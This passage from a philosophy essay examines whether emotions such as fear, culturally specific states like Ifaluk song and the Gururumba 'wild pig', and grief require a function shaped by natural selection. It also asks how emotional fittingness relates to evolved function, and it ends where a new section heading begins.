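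He also thinks that some learning gives a state only a vague function. Infants learn to recognise individual faces through a mechanism that plausibly evolved for that purpose, so what they learn inherits a specific function. Classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one thing goes with another, is much more general. What the animal learns this way inherits only the function of tracking something useful that correlates with the input, until it guides behaviour that receives its own feedback. On this view, when the bite first linked D to the alarm, the link had no precise function. But if humans have a learning mechanism specifically for threats, the link could have inherited the function of tracking danger straight away.

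Some learned fears involve no feedback. A boy may become afraid of dogs by watching his mother flinch whenever one comes near. He has never fled from a dog, so fleeing has never rewarded him. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that many learning processes are not selection processes, and that this is a problem for theories on which content requires selection. Shea would look for another stabilising process, such as cultural evolution, if families have passed on a fear of dogs because it protected them. Otherwise, the boy's fear would have to get its content from the evolved alarm state that his mother's flinching connected to dogs. That seems enough to make his fear about danger, which again suggests that learning added a trigger and evolution supplied the formal object.

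### Is this really content?

Hutto argues that functions of this kind don't give a state any content. In his view, a state has content only if its function is to represent things as being a certain way, whereas selection and learning only give it the function of guiding responses to certain things. He therefore keeps most of Prinz's theory but drops the claim that emotions represent. On his revised version, fear is *directed* at danger because our ancestors' fear responded to danger, but fear isn't true or false.

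Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply to a version of this argument that Hutto developed with the philosopher Erik Myin. They separate two requirements that the argument conflates, that a state with content can be true or false and that it can represent the same thing in different ways. As an example of the second, the girl might fear the dog next door and feel fond of a puppy in an old photograph without realising that they are the same animal.

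Mann and Pain think Millikan's theory meets the requirement that a signal can be true or false. They agree with Hutto and Myin that correlation plus function isn't enough, but say Millikan doesn't rely on it. Smoke goes with fire whether or not anyone uses it as a sign, so it can't be false. But the frog's visual system and tongue evolved together, and the tongue does its job only if the visual signal matches the world in a certain way. The signal is true if there is a fly and false if there is only a shadow. Hutto and Myin accept these facts about the frog and also use functions to say when its responses go wrong, so Mann and Pain suspect that the dispute on this point may be only verbal.

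They deny that a theory of content has to meet the other requirement, because Millikan claims to explain cases like the puppy without it. This is more controversial, but a theory of fear can probably leave the problem to a theory of perception or belief. The girl's different reactions to the dog and the photograph depend on how she identifies the animal, and her fear can be about danger either way.

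Much of this dispute matters less to a definition of emotion than it seems to. Hutto himself credits Prinz's theory with making sense of emotions that don't suit the situation, and on his own version, fear of a harmless dog can still count as having gone wrong. Neither version explains why fear is an emotion. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe objects that an account that applies equally to people and smoke alarms can't explain emotional experience, and points out that a pupil widening in dim light would also count as being about the dimness. This objection is fair against anyone who thinks aboutness is all there is to emotion, but a theorist can use functions to explain what fear is about and something else, such as control precedence, to explain what makes it an emotion.

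### Could a warm glow have meant danger?

Another objection is that these theories make the connection between a feeling and what it represents arbitrary. If a racing heart represents danger only because of its history, then a warm, relaxed glow could have represented danger instead, if it had acquired the function of detecting it. The feeling of fear would be like the word "danger", which could have meant anything. But fear doesn't seem arbitrary in this way. Ratcliffe makes a related complaint, that Prinz's theory completely separates what an emotion is about from how it feels.

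Prinz can answer that selection favored pairing danger with a racing heart because a racing heart prepares the body to run and a relaxed glow doesn't. This makes the pairing unsurprising but not necessary, since a glow with the right history would still represent danger on his theory. Scarantino has a better answer. If fear also directs the person to avoid the danger, then a state that left her relaxed and inclined to stay would not have the content of fear, whatever caused it.

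Learning makes the connection between fear and its triggers quite arbitrary, as Fido's fear of a fumbling sound shows. Conditioning gave Fido a new trigger for fear, but he still responds by hiding, as he would from any other threat. Neither answer will satisfy someone who thinks that the feeling of fear presents the world as dangerous independently of history or behaviour. That person would have to explain how a feeling could do this, which is the problem teleosemantics was meant to solve.

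## Do emotions found in only some cultures refute evolutionary definitions?

A child who learns to fear dogs gives an old emotion a new trigger. Some anthropologists and psychologists think that cultures can do more than this, and create emotions that outsiders don't have. If they are right, there is a simple argument against any definition that requires natural selection to have shaped an emotion:

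1. Some human emotions exist because of the practices of a particular culture, not because natural selection favoured them.
2. So a state can be an emotion even if natural selection never favoured it.

The conclusion follows, so everything depends on whether there are such emotions.

### Wild pigs, justified anger and the wish to be loved

In 1964 the anthropologist Philip Newman described a condition that the Gururumba, a farming people in the highlands of New Guinea, call "being a wild pig". A man suddenly runs wild, bursts into houses, takes things of little value and attacks bystanders. The Gururumba say the ghost of someone who died recently has bitten him, and they compare him to a domestic pig that has escaped. It happens mainly to men between about 25 and 35, who are often struggling with the debts that come with marriage. Afterwards, people tend to expect less of the man and put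 less pressure on him to repay his debts.

The anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied emotions on Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll. She translates the islanders' word *fago* as "compassion/love/sadness". They feel *fago* for people who are ill, bereaved or about to leave the island, and it moves them to feed and look after those people.

Another Ifaluk word, *song*, means something like justified anger. *The Odd Couple* (Mallon and Stich 2000) summarises Lutz's account of it. People become *song* when others break a taboo, fail to share, or are lazy or loud. They may refuse to eat with the offender, gossip so that he hears of it indirectly, or in extreme cases fast or threaten suicide, but they rarely resort to violence. The offender typically feels *metagu*, a kind of anxiety, and apologises or sends a gift. In a dispute, the Ifaluk hold that only one side can really be *song*, whatever the other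 side thinks it is feeling.

The third example is *amae*, which the Japanese psychiatrist Takeo Doi described as "a sense of helplessness and the desire to be loved". The philosopher Rom Harré claimed that it is quite distinct from anything in the adult repertoire of Western cultures. His claim covers only adults, though, and Western toddlers plainly want their parents to indulge them. Amae may therefore be something that children everywhere feel and that Japanese culture names and allows to continue into adulthood.

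### Social roles and learned concepts

The psychologist James Averill holds that all emotions are partly products of culture. He defines an emotion as a transitory social role, or socially constituted syndrome, that includes an appraisal of the situation (quoted in Lepine 2012). On this view, being angry is a little like being a bride, because social rules specify what may start the role, what the person should do in it and how long it should last. Unlike a bride, the angry person experiences the role as something that has come over him, so other people partly excuse what he does. Averill's theory fits the wild pig very well, because the Gururumba know what a man in this condition does and don't hold him fully responsible.

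Barrett's view, psychological constructionism, starts with processes inside the individual. The brain constantly regulates the body, which makes a person feel more or less pleasant and more or less stirred up. These feelings become an emotion when her brain makes sense of them, in her situation, using a concept she has learned. A woman whose heart is pounding before a speech may be afraid or excited, depending on which concept her brain applies. Unlike someone from Chicago, an Ifaluk woman can be *song*, because she has learned the concept.

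Barrett's constructionist theory threatens evolutionary definitions more than any single emotion found in only some cultures does. In her account, evolution supplied bodily regulation and the ability to learn concepts, but according to Scarantino, constructionists deny that any mechanisms are specialised for emotion. If they are right, neither fear nor the Japanese emotion amae is an adaptation.

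Infants pose one difficulty for Barrett's view that emotions depend on learned concepts. Griffiths and Scarantino (2008), in *Emotions in the Wild*, discuss evidence that babies struggle angrily when someone holds them too tightly, and that two-month-olds smile coyly while looking away, as embarrassed adults do. Neither reaction can depend on a learned concept of anger or embarrassment. Barrett could reply that these are only forms of distress or arousal, but that would make her view partly a proposal about which states to call "emotions". The psychologist Brian Parkinson and his colleagues suggest a compromise in which culture reshapes emotions that children already have. They think nobody first learns to get angry by following cultural rules.

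### Grief and regret in 2,474 languages

Ethnographers usually study one society at a time, which makes it hard to know how unusual Ifaluk is. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages in 20 families. They looked for *colexification*, the use of one word for two concepts. Persian, for example, has a word that means both "grief" and "regret", while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both "grief" and "anxiety". Languages tend to colexify concepts that their speakers find similar.

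For each language family, Jackson and colleagues built a network linking the concepts that share words, and used it to sort the concepts into clusters. They then scored how well each pair of families agreed, with 1 meaning identical clusters and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one family groups grief with regret and anxiety with fear, while another groups grief with anxiety and regret with fear. Each family joins two of the six possible pairs of concepts, and the two families have no pair in common. By chance they would share an average of 2 × 2/6, or two-thirds of a pair, and the most they could share is two, so their score is (0 − 2/3) / (2 − 2/3) = −0.5.

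The average score for emotions was only 0.09, compared with 0.35 for colours. When Jackson and colleagues kept only the pairs of language families that agreed more than chance would predict, the averages rose to 0.22 and 0.41. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages. Geographically closer families had more similar clusters, though distance accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

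Pleasantness and bodily arousal also predicted the clusters across families. Two hundred people online rated the concepts on these two dimensions and four others: dominance, certainty, sociability and whether the emotion involves approach or avoidance. Pleasantness was the best predictor of which concepts clustered together in 13 of the 19 families the researchers could analyse, and arousal was the best in the other six. The other four dimensions were much weaker predictors.

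This is strong evidence that emotion words rarely have exact translations, but much weaker evidence that the emotions themselves differ. A language can use one word for two different things, as Russian does for hand and arm. Some Austronesian languages use one word for "pity" and "love", which makes fago look less unusual, since the Ifaluk language belongs to that family. But an Ifaluk speaker may be in different states when she feels fago for a sick child and for a departing brother. In *Anthropology and emotion*, Beatty argues that approaches based on meaning and discourse tend to miss what matters to the people concerned, and therefore miss what makes the emotion what it is.

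The shared structure doesn't settle the matter either. Barrett would predict it, since in her theory emotions are built from pleasantness and arousal. But fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly arousing, so the importance of these two dimensions everywhere doesn't show whether humans also have separate evolved systems for fear and anger. Lindquist (2022) draws the moderate conclusion that, beyond some basic similarities, cultures may conceptualise emotions differently.

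Hoemann (2023) looked beyond single words in *What We Can Learn About Emotion by Talking With the Hadza*, comparing how Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and people in North Carolina described emotional events. The Americans mostly talked about their own feelings and judgments. The Hadza talked more about actions, bodily sensations, their surroundings, immediate needs and what other people were going through. This challenges the assumption that people everywhere think of emotions mainly as private feelings. It is less of a problem for functional definitions, because they focus on much the same things the Hadza emphasised.

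### Is song just anger with local rules?

Many evolutionary psychologists would say that song is the local form of an emotion everyone has. The psychologist Richard Lazarus proposed that anger is an innate response to "a demeaning offense against me and mine". People have to learn what counts as demeaning, so an Ifaluk chief may be furious about a broken taboo that would leave a visitor unmoved. Culture also affects what people do once they are angry. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Ekman, Japanese participants watched unpleasant films with an authority figure present. They began to make negative expressions but immediately covered them with a polite smile. When they watched alone, they didn't hide their expressions.

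A rule against showing an emotion can make the emotion seem absent. The anthropologist Jean Briggs reported in 1970 that anger was unknown among the Inuit she lived with. But in *Emotions Have Many Faces*, Briggs describes how the camp ostracised her for expressing emotion inappropriately. Her hosts must have recognised the emotion to disapprove of it. They may have felt it too and learned not to show it, though her ostracism alone doesn't prove that.

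Mallon and Stich argue that much of this dispute is about what emotion words refer to. If a word like "anger" refers only to a state that fits most of what English speakers believe about anger, including that racial insults provoke it and that it sometimes leads to violence, then there is no anger on Ifaluk, because no state there fits that description. By the same reasoning, the Ifaluk emotion *song* does not exist in Chicago. Mallon and Stich call this a *thick description* theory of meaning, and suspect that many social constructionists hold something like it. But if "anger" refers to an inner mechanism, even one about which people have many false or merely local beliefs, then both places may have anger. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether anger exists on Ifaluk while agreeing about the psychology of people in both places.

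Mallon and Stich think it hardly matters who is right about what emotion words mean. If the thick description theory is correct, evolutionary psychologists can invent a technical term such as "core-fear" for the mechanism that different cultures' versions of fear share. They can then say that core-fear is universal, which is all they wanted to claim.

This seems right about song, and it shows that a culturally local emotion can have an evolutionary history. A definition could require that natural selection shaped the core of each emotion and leave the rest to culture. Song could also be local for the less interesting reason that the word seems to describe a person's moral position as well as her state of mind, much as "widow" describes a woman's history as well as her grief. If two neighbours are equally furious with each other but only one is in the right, the Ifaluk say that only she is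 song.

But the dispute is also empirical. Although Mallon and Stich say that the two sides don't fundamentally disagree about the mechanisms behind emotions, Barrett denies that an innate mechanism for fear or anger exists. If she is right, the name "core-fear" refers to nothing. The evidence is mixed. The Fore of New Guinea, who had seen few if any Western faces, could match photographs of such faces to emotional stories, but Jackson and colleagues note that studies which give people less guidance have found more variation.

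It is also not obvious which universal emotion could be the core of "being a wild pig". The man's behaviour looks partly like rage and partly like panic, but neither explains why he takes things of little value.

### Is the wild man pretending?

Griffiths treats being a wild pig as a "socially sustained pretence". A man in this state follows a pattern that his society recognises. He need not be lying, since both he and his neighbours believe that he can't help it. If the pretence isn't an emotion, it can't be a counterexample to an evolutionary definition of emotion.

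The wild man's behaviour benefits him, but Griffiths and Scarantino show that this is not enough to make it a pretence. Ten-pin bowlers rarely smile after a strike while facing away from their friends, but often smile after a poor shot when they turn round. Cockerels of one breed make a fuss over good food only if hens are nearby, and nobody thinks they are pretending. Griffiths and Scarantino also describe sulking as a way of holding out for a better deal in a relationship, and a sulking husband may be sincerely upset. The wild man may likewise be getting a better deal from his creditors without pretending.

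A better test would be how much control the state has over him. If he went on running when nobody could see him, ignored injuries and couldn't stop even when someone offered to cancel his debts, his state would have the control precedence that many theorists regard as the mark of an emotion. If he stopped as soon as he got what he wanted, "pretence" would be a better description. His state may also combine the two. Griffiths and Scarantino point out that a long emotional episode can contain shorter, more automatic reactions. For example, a man who is poked in the back may whirl round in anger and then decide what to do about it. In *Basic Emotions, Complex Emotions, Machiavellian Emotions*, Griffiths (2002) considers the relation between such basic emotions and more complex episodes one of the most pressing issues in the philosophy of emotion.

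Nobody seems to have the evidence that this test requires. Outbreaks similar to the wild pig have occurred elsewhere in the highlands, but some accounts are not very reliable. Strathern, Juillerat and Marris (1977), in *Souvenirs de « folie » chez les Wiru*, examine stories of a collective outbreak among the Wiru when Europeans began to govern them, and find signs of embellishment in what may be real history. The wild pig is therefore a poor case for refuting evolutionary definitions.

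Calling every awkward case a pretence would be just as unsatisfactory. Averill thinks that much of Western emotional life consists of roles too, and falling in love has fairly well-known rules about who, when and how. If following a cultural pattern disqualified a state from being an emotion, many familiar emotions might not count as emotions either.

### Guilt, gratitude and contempt

Scarantino accepts that some emotions come from culture but argues that they still have a history of selection. As human societies grew more complicated, they faced new recurring problems. His examples include guilt, which repairs relationships; gratitude, which supports cooperation; and contempt, which he thinks spread because it distances people from anyone who seems to threaten their group's identity.

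Cultural selection can work without genetic change. Suppose some families on an island teach their children to respond to offences with gossip and fasting, while others teach them to fight. If the fighting families keep losing allies and their children begin to copy the calmer ones, the calmer response spreads because it settles disputes. Settling disputes is then its selected-effects function. The response could malfunction, for example if the gossip started a feud.

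It is hard to show that this kind of cultural selection happened. Griffiths and Scarantino describe a study in which only 28 per cent of people who reported feeling guilty thought they had helped to cause the event. Other people felt guilty after someone close to them accused them unfairly. This makes sense if guilt helps to repair relationships, since an unfair accusation can damage a friendship as much as a fair one. But these findings are evidence of what guilt does now, and they don't show why it spread. The geographical pattern that Jackson and colleagues found suggests that people inherit or borrow ways of thinking about emotions, which cultural selection requires. It doesn't show that some ways spread because they worked better, since neighbouring peoples also share many words that are no more useful than the alternatives.

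Griffiths and Scarantino hold that human infants can develop a wide range of emotional patterns, some of which have never been selected for and may never have existed before. A new way of raising children might produce such a pattern in a single generation. If it interrupted people's plans and drove their actions as guilt does, it would be strange to deny that it was an emotion until cultural selection had had time to favour it. This case is harder for Scarantino's definition than any of the ethnographic examples.

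Even if Scarantino can answer this objection, his reply commits him to rejecting premise 2 of the argument from history. If cultural selection gave guilt its function, then genetic evolution is not the only source of emotional functions. A defender of that premise might answer that cultural selection works only because humans evolved the ability to learn from each other, so guilt's function still depends indirectly on genetic evolution. But an indirect connection like this wouldn't exclude machines, because the engineers who build them evolved too.

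## Does grief have an evolved function, and does its being an emotion depend on that?

It is hard to see what grief achieves, whereas fear can save a life and guilt can mend a friendship. Grief can last for months, it disrupts sleep and appetite, and it can't bring back the dead. Winegard, Reynolds and colleagues (2014), in *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment*, add that the dead can't compensate the griever for this harm. Yet hardly anyone would deny that grief is an emotion, so it is the standard hard case for definitions that require every emotion to have a function produced by natural selection.

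The harms of grief may include an earlier death. Moon, Kondo and colleagues (2011), in *Widowhood and Mortality*, combined 15 studies covering 2.26 million people. In the first six months after their loss, widowed people were 41 per cent more likely to die than comparable married people, and after that 14 per cent more likely. The overall increase was 23 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, though the increase for women could have been due to chance. Korhonen, Lehto and Rissanen (2025), in *Widowhood mortality among married and cohabiting partners*, found larger effects among Finns who were between 40 and 65 in 1995. In the first three years after losing a spouse, women died at 1.65 times the rate of similar married women, and men at 2.72 times that of similar married men.

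These figures measure the harm from losing a spouse, which isn't the same as the harm from grieving. A widower may also lose income, company and the person who made sure he saw a doctor. Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues measured grief itself in 1,735 Danes who lost a relative to illness (*Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives*, 2025). Between three and ten years after the relative's death, 23 of the 107 people with persistently high grief died, compared with 49 of the 670 whose grief stayed low. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death was still 1.88 times as high in the high-grief group. But that group had also taken more antidepressants before the bereavement, so an earlier vulnerability may explain part of the difference.

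### Beaks, spandrels and tears

An *adaptation* is a trait that natural selection favoured because of something it does. When a drought leaves only tough seeds, finches with larger beaks eat better and have more offspring, so their large beaks are an adaptation for cracking seeds.

A *byproduct* exists because it comes with something else that selection favoured. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues saw adaptations everywhere, and compared byproducts to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left when a dome rests on rounded arches. Putting a dome on such arches always creates these spaces, although the mosaics in St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

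In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word *exaptation* for a trait that is now useful for something selection did not build it for. Tears may at first have been an exaptation for getting help. Darwin thought they originated in a reflex that protected infants' eyes during screaming, and Dashti and Goncalves (2026), in *On the nature of grief*, argue that they later brought adults comfort and help. Gould and Vrba kept the word "function" for adaptations and said that exaptations have only "effects". On their usage, getting help became a function of tears only if selection later shaped tears for it, as Dashti and Goncalves think it did.

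### The price of attachment

The psychiatrist John Bowlby traced grief to the bond between infant and mother. An infant that stays close to its mother is more likely to survive, so selection favoured infants that become distressed when she is gone. At first they protest, crying and searching for her. If she doesn't return, they fall into despair and become quiet and withdrawn. Protest can bring a living mother back. Despair may help too, since an infant whose search has failed can save energy and avoid predators by waiting quietly.

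The psychologist John Archer, whose book *The Nature of Grief* covers reactions to many kinds of loss, thinks that grief is a byproduct of attachment. *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief* (Nesse, 2005) reports his argument that grief reduces fitness too much for selection to have favoured it, but that attachment is enormously valuable, has to survive absences, and has not been produced by selection without grief. Humans know that death is permanent but still react much like animals searching for lost kin.

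Experiments on prairie voles, small rodents that form lifelong pairs, support part of this. Bosch, Nair and colleagues (2009), in *The CRF System Mediates Increased Passive Stress-Coping Behavior*, separated some males from their mates and others from their brothers. Only the males that had lost a mate became more passive, for example floating instead of swimming when placed in water. Scientific American's *Love Hurts* adds that males with a mate had more of a stress hormone called CRF in one part of the brain, whether or not they had been separated from her. Bonding seems to prepare a vole for distress, as one would expect if grief comes with attachment.

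The same experiment also raises a problem for Archer. When Bosch and colleagues blocked the receptors for CRF, the separated males stopped being passive but still preferred their own mates, so a drug can remove part of the response to loss and leave the bond in place. Archer could reply that perhaps no mutation has ever had the drug's effect. The experiment also doesn't show that voles without any separation distress would keep their mates in the wild. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* suggests that in the wild this distress may drive voles back to their partners.

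### A mother at the water's edge

Nesse thinks grief is probably useful in itself, as a kind of sadness that selection shaped specifically for the death of people close to us. He imagines a mother whose child has just drowned. She searches, calls for help and gets her other children out of the water. Afterwards she keeps thinking about what she could have done, and she keeps her children away from the same danger. A mother without these tendencies might suffer less and live longer, but her surviving children would be at greater risk. Grief could then spread because it protects relatives, who share the mourner's genes, even if it harms the mourner.

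Nesse argues that pain and fever are so harmful that they must have large benefits, and that the same may be true of grief. This doesn't count against Archer, who agrees that some benefit outweighs the harm of grief but thinks that benefit comes from attachment.

Evidence about kinship is more useful. If grief protects genes, it should depend on how closely people are related as well as on how close they feel. Nesse cites studies in which people estimated grief to be stronger for closer genetic relatives, and strongest for children just reaching adulthood, who have most of their reproductive life ahead. He also says that parents grieve no less for a teenager who had become surly and distant. But many of these findings rest on estimates of grief, and Nesse accepts that kinship and attachment go together so often that their effects are hard to separate.

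Nesse also hoped to learn what grief does by studying people who lacked it. In a study of older couples, 17 per cent of bereaved spouses said six months after the death that they had never felt intense pain or grief. People who reported little grief had had marriages much like everyone else's, and they seemed to adapt well. These results appear to count against both theories. If grief is an unavoidable consequence of attachment, people with ordinary marriages should have grieved, and if grief is useful, people without it should have been worse off. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because some of the people who denied grieving also reported painful waves of missing their spouse, and elderly widows usually have no small children whom grief might prompt them to protect.

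### What mourners show other people

Winegard and colleagues propose that grief is an honest signal of commitment. People want friends who will stand by them when there is nothing to gain, but anyone can promise to be such a friend. On this account, months of grief over someone who can give nothing in return are convincing because such grief is disabling and therefore hard to fake.

People judge each other by their grief. Nesse mentions a man convicted of murdering his wife mainly because he showed so little grief at the news of her death. But people would treat grief as a sign of love even if it were a byproduct of attachment, so such judgments don't show that selection favoured grief as a signal. Many people also cry in secret, which seems to count against grief being a signal, although a signal that people can't turn off when alone may be more convincing to others.

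Signalling to potential friends is also unlikely to explain a vole's passivity. At most, signalling explains what selection added to an older response. Dashti and Goncalves combine the theories in roughly this way. They think grief builds on the distress of separation and an ancient tendency to stop making useless efforts, and that humans later evolved visible signs of grief such as tears. This seems more plausible than explaining all of grief with a single theory, but they present it as a scenario, not an established history.

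### If grief is a byproduct

If Archer is right, anyone who says that an emotion must have a selected-effects function has to deny that grief is an emotion or change the definition. Denying it seems wrong. A widow's grief is intense and lasting, it is about her husband, and it affects almost everything she does. A discovery about the evolution of attachment would hardly show that she had been wrong to call it an emotion. May (2026), in *Why Do We Grieve?*, calls grief an emotion and suggests, without obvious contradiction, that it may be an unavoidable consequence of emotions that are useful in childhood.

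A theorist could reply that scientific definitions may overrule ordinary usage, as they did when biologists classified whales as mammals instead of fish. But whales have far more in common with other mammals than with fish, whereas putting grief in a different category from sadness would separate two states that are alike in most other ways.

Denying that grief is a single emotion might also help. *Grief as a Socially Embedded Process* (2026) describes it as a narrative process partly shaped by social norms, and Nesse cites researchers who find about 15 emotions in it. A widow may be angry one day and relieved the next. A process made up of emotions wouldn't need a function of its own. But the process includes yearning for the dead person, which looks like an emotion and might itself be a byproduct, so the same problem arises for yearning.

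### Three ways to save the definition

The most promising reply is that the function belongs to the attachment system. According to Sadino and Donaldson's *Prairie voles as a model for adaptive reward remodeling*, the motivation that makes separated partners seek each other out becomes yearning when reunion is impossible. Yearning could then have the selected-effects function of bringing people back together, even though it can't do so after a death. Similarly, panic has the function of helping people escape, even when it occurs in a supermarket queue where there is nothing to escape from.

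This reply works only for the parts of grief that belong to the attachment system's function. Searching and yearning plausibly do, but eight months of listlessness may be just a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. The reply also implies that grief is much the same emotion as missing a husband who is away. Nesse thinks they differ, because news of a death can cause intense grief even if the death happened months ago and far away. The separation hasn't changed, but the mourner now knows that it is permanent.

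A second reply is that selection may have kept grief for a new reason, just as it has kept ostrich wings for balance and display. If mourners received more help and therefore left more descendants, grief could have acquired a function however it began. Dashti and Goncalves describe a study of wild baboons that provides some evidence of present benefits. Stress hormones rose in 22 females that had lost close relatives, and over the next three months their average number of grooming partners rose from 1.86 to 3.79. Their distress may have driven them to find new companions. But researchers would need evidence that less distressed baboons left fewer descendants to show that selection maintained the distress for this reason. On this view, the earliest mourners would also have had no emotion of grief, just as the first animal to freeze would have had no fear.

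The third reply restricts the definition to some emotions. Fear and anger might need selected functions while grief belongs to another category, much as Griffiths separates affect programs from other emotions. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the argument from history, which could then show only that machines lack some emotions.

Nesse's definition avoids the problem more easily, because it requires selection to have shaped an emotion but not to have given it a particular function. He has no doubt that selection shaped the mechanisms behind grief. If that is enough, grief qualifies even if it is a byproduct. But selection also shaped the mechanisms people use to solve crosswords, so this requirement does little to distinguish emotions from anything else an evolved brain does. It mainly excludes systems that didn't evolve, and the definition includes no reason for excluding them.

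### Laying a place for the dead

Grief can have a causal-role function whatever its history. The philosopher Michael Cholbi explains grief in terms of *practical identity*, a person's understanding of who she is and what makes her life and actions worthwhile, which can include being someone's wife or father. In Cholbi's view, we grieve for people in whom we have invested our practical identities, and their deaths force us to revise those identities. A widow who has planned her weekends around her husband for forty years has to decide how to spend them and what matters to her now. Grief keeps her attention on such questions through a series of emotions, and Cholbi thinks she can come to know herself better this way. In Cummins's terms, the analysed capacity is her ability to revise her practical identity, and the function of grief is what it contributes to that ability.

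*Adapting to loss* (2025) suggests a similar role for grief, based on a computer model that learns from rewards and replays its memories. On this account, grieving helps people unlearn old habits so that they can find other sources of reward. Nesse notes that bereaved people often set the table for a dead spouse, the kind of habit they would have to unlearn.

It is less clear that grief helps people form a new practical identity. Nesse reports growing evidence that how much people think about the dead has little effect on how well they recover. In a meta-analysis cited in *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*, about one in ten bereaved adults had prolonged grief disorder, in which longing and preoccupation persist and make it hard to return to ordinary life. For these people, grief may be making it harder to form a new practical identity.

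A causal-role definition that required grief to be useful would therefore have trouble too. A man who still lays a place for his wife ten years after her death may have revised nothing, but he is surely grieving. Cummins's notion of function doesn't require usefulness, since a state can have a function in sustaining a phobia. A theorist could define grief, roughly, as a state caused by the loss of a loved one that keeps the mourner's attention on that person, makes the mourner long for them and makes other goals matter less. The man fits this description whether or not his grief helps him, and he would still fit it if Archer turned out to be right.

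## Is a fitting emotion one that performs its evolved function?

People can grieve by mistake, whatever grief is for. If the army wrongly tells a woman that her husband has died, her grief is sincere and understandable, but she has lost nobody. Scarantino uses an emotion's selected-effects function to explain such mistakes, and this is one of the best reasons for including past selection in a definition of emotion. That reason would disappear if something else could explain why some emotions fit their objects and others don't.

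In 1963 the philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished an emotion's *particular object*, which is what the emotion is about, from its *formal object*, the property the emotion ascribes to that thing. If a boy is afraid of a spider, the spider is the particular object and danger is the formal object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives slights as the usual formal object of anger, and failures to live up to one's ideals as that of shame. An emotion is *fitting* if its particular object has the property the emotion ascribes to it. The boy's fear is fitting if the spider is dangerous.

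The psychologist Lazarus, who called anger a response to a demeaning offence, drew up a very similar list. But as Scarantino explains, psychologists use such lists to describe the evaluations that cause emotions, whereas philosophers use them to describe when emotions are appropriate. A man may be angry because he takes a remark as a slight, but his anger is fitting only if the remark was a slight.

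An emotion can be justified without being fitting. A swimmer who sees a realistic but harmless model shark beside her has good reason to be afraid, though her fear is unfitting. Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, describe the reverse case. A notoriously unreliable friend tells you that a distant relative has died, and you believe it and become sad. If the relative has died, your sadness is fitting but unjustified.

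### A cruel joke can still be funny

In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued that whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from whether it is morally good or useful to feel. They used the term "moralistic fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gives the example of a clever, cutting joke about a friend. A good friend might be angry instead of amused, but that doesn't make the joke less funny. Someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound should try not to feel disgust, for the soldier's sake, but the wound is still just as disgusting.

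An emotion's usefulness is no better a guide to whether it is fitting. A customer who has lost his receipt may get a refund by raging at a blameless shop assistant. His anger is useful but unfitting, because the assistant hasn't wronged him. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, mentions a recently widowed parent whose full grief would be entirely fitting but might harm the children.

Fittingness also depends on how strong the emotion is. One of Mason's characters, Sophie, makes a minor social blunder and decides she can never go back. Some embarrassment would be fitting, but hers is out of proportion.

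These distinctions suggest that fittingness isn't the same as performing an evolved function. If present usefulness doesn't make an emotion fitting, usefulness to our ancestors probably doesn't either. But fittingness and evolved function could be closely connected, because fear presumably helped our ancestors mainly when there was something to be afraid of.

### Four fears

A grizzly charges at a hiker, and her fear gets her into her car in time. Her fear is fitting because the bear is dangerous. It also protects her from danger, which is presumably why selection favoured fear.

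Other fears are unfitting even though the system behind them is working as it was selected to. Suppose a leopard made one in 20 of the rustles that an ancestral human heard in the bushes. Running away always worked and used 1 unit of energy, while staying put did harm equivalent to losing 100 units if there was a leopard and no harm otherwise. Over 20 typical rustles, someone who always ran would lose 20 units and someone who always stayed would lose 100. Selection would therefore favour running every time, although 19 of the 20 alarms would be false. With these invented numbers, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 100. If a woman who inherited this system runs from a lizard, her fear of the lizard is unfitting, but nothing in her is malfunctioning.

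Her fear is fitting if she is afraid of the risk, since a 1-in-20 chance of meeting a leopard is itself a danger, but not if she is afraid of the animal in the bush, which is a harmless lizard.

The third fear is of something that none of our ancestors faced. D'Arms points out that people can be very afraid that a cybercriminal has got into their bank account. If one has, the fear is fitting, but selection can't have favoured fear for protecting bank accounts. Someone could answer that the function of fear is to deal with danger in general. The fear would then perform its function if it made the victim phone the bank, even though it wasn't selected for this particular danger. But a fitting fear can fail to perform even the general function, as it did when the hiker was too frightened to run from the bear.

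Suppose an infection damages a man's brain and leaves him terrified of wooden spoons. His fear is unfitting, and the system producing it no longer does what selection favoured it for.

| Fear | Is it fitting? | Does it work as selected? |
|---|---|---|
| Of a charging bear | Yes | Yes |
| Of a lizard rustling in a bush | No | Yes |
| Of a cybercriminal | Yes | Not selected for this danger |
| Of wooden spoons, after brain damage | No | No |

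So a fitting emotion isn't simply one that performs its evolved function. The function of fear may still explain why danger, rather than something else, makes fear fitting. Teleosemantics allows a working system to produce a false representation, as when a frog snaps at a shadow, and the woman's fear of the lizard could be the same kind of mistake.

The modest proposal has trouble with emotions that selection may have favoured for their harmful effects. Suppose biologists discovered that anger at strangers spread because it helped groups drive their neighbours off good land, whether or not the neighbours had done anything wrong. Anger at peaceful neighbours with good land would then seem to be fitting on this proposal. Yet these neighbours have done nothing to merit anger, and the discovery would hardly change anyone's mind about that. A defender could say that this state isn't really anger,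 but it might feel and look like anger and lead to the same actions.

### Two submersibles

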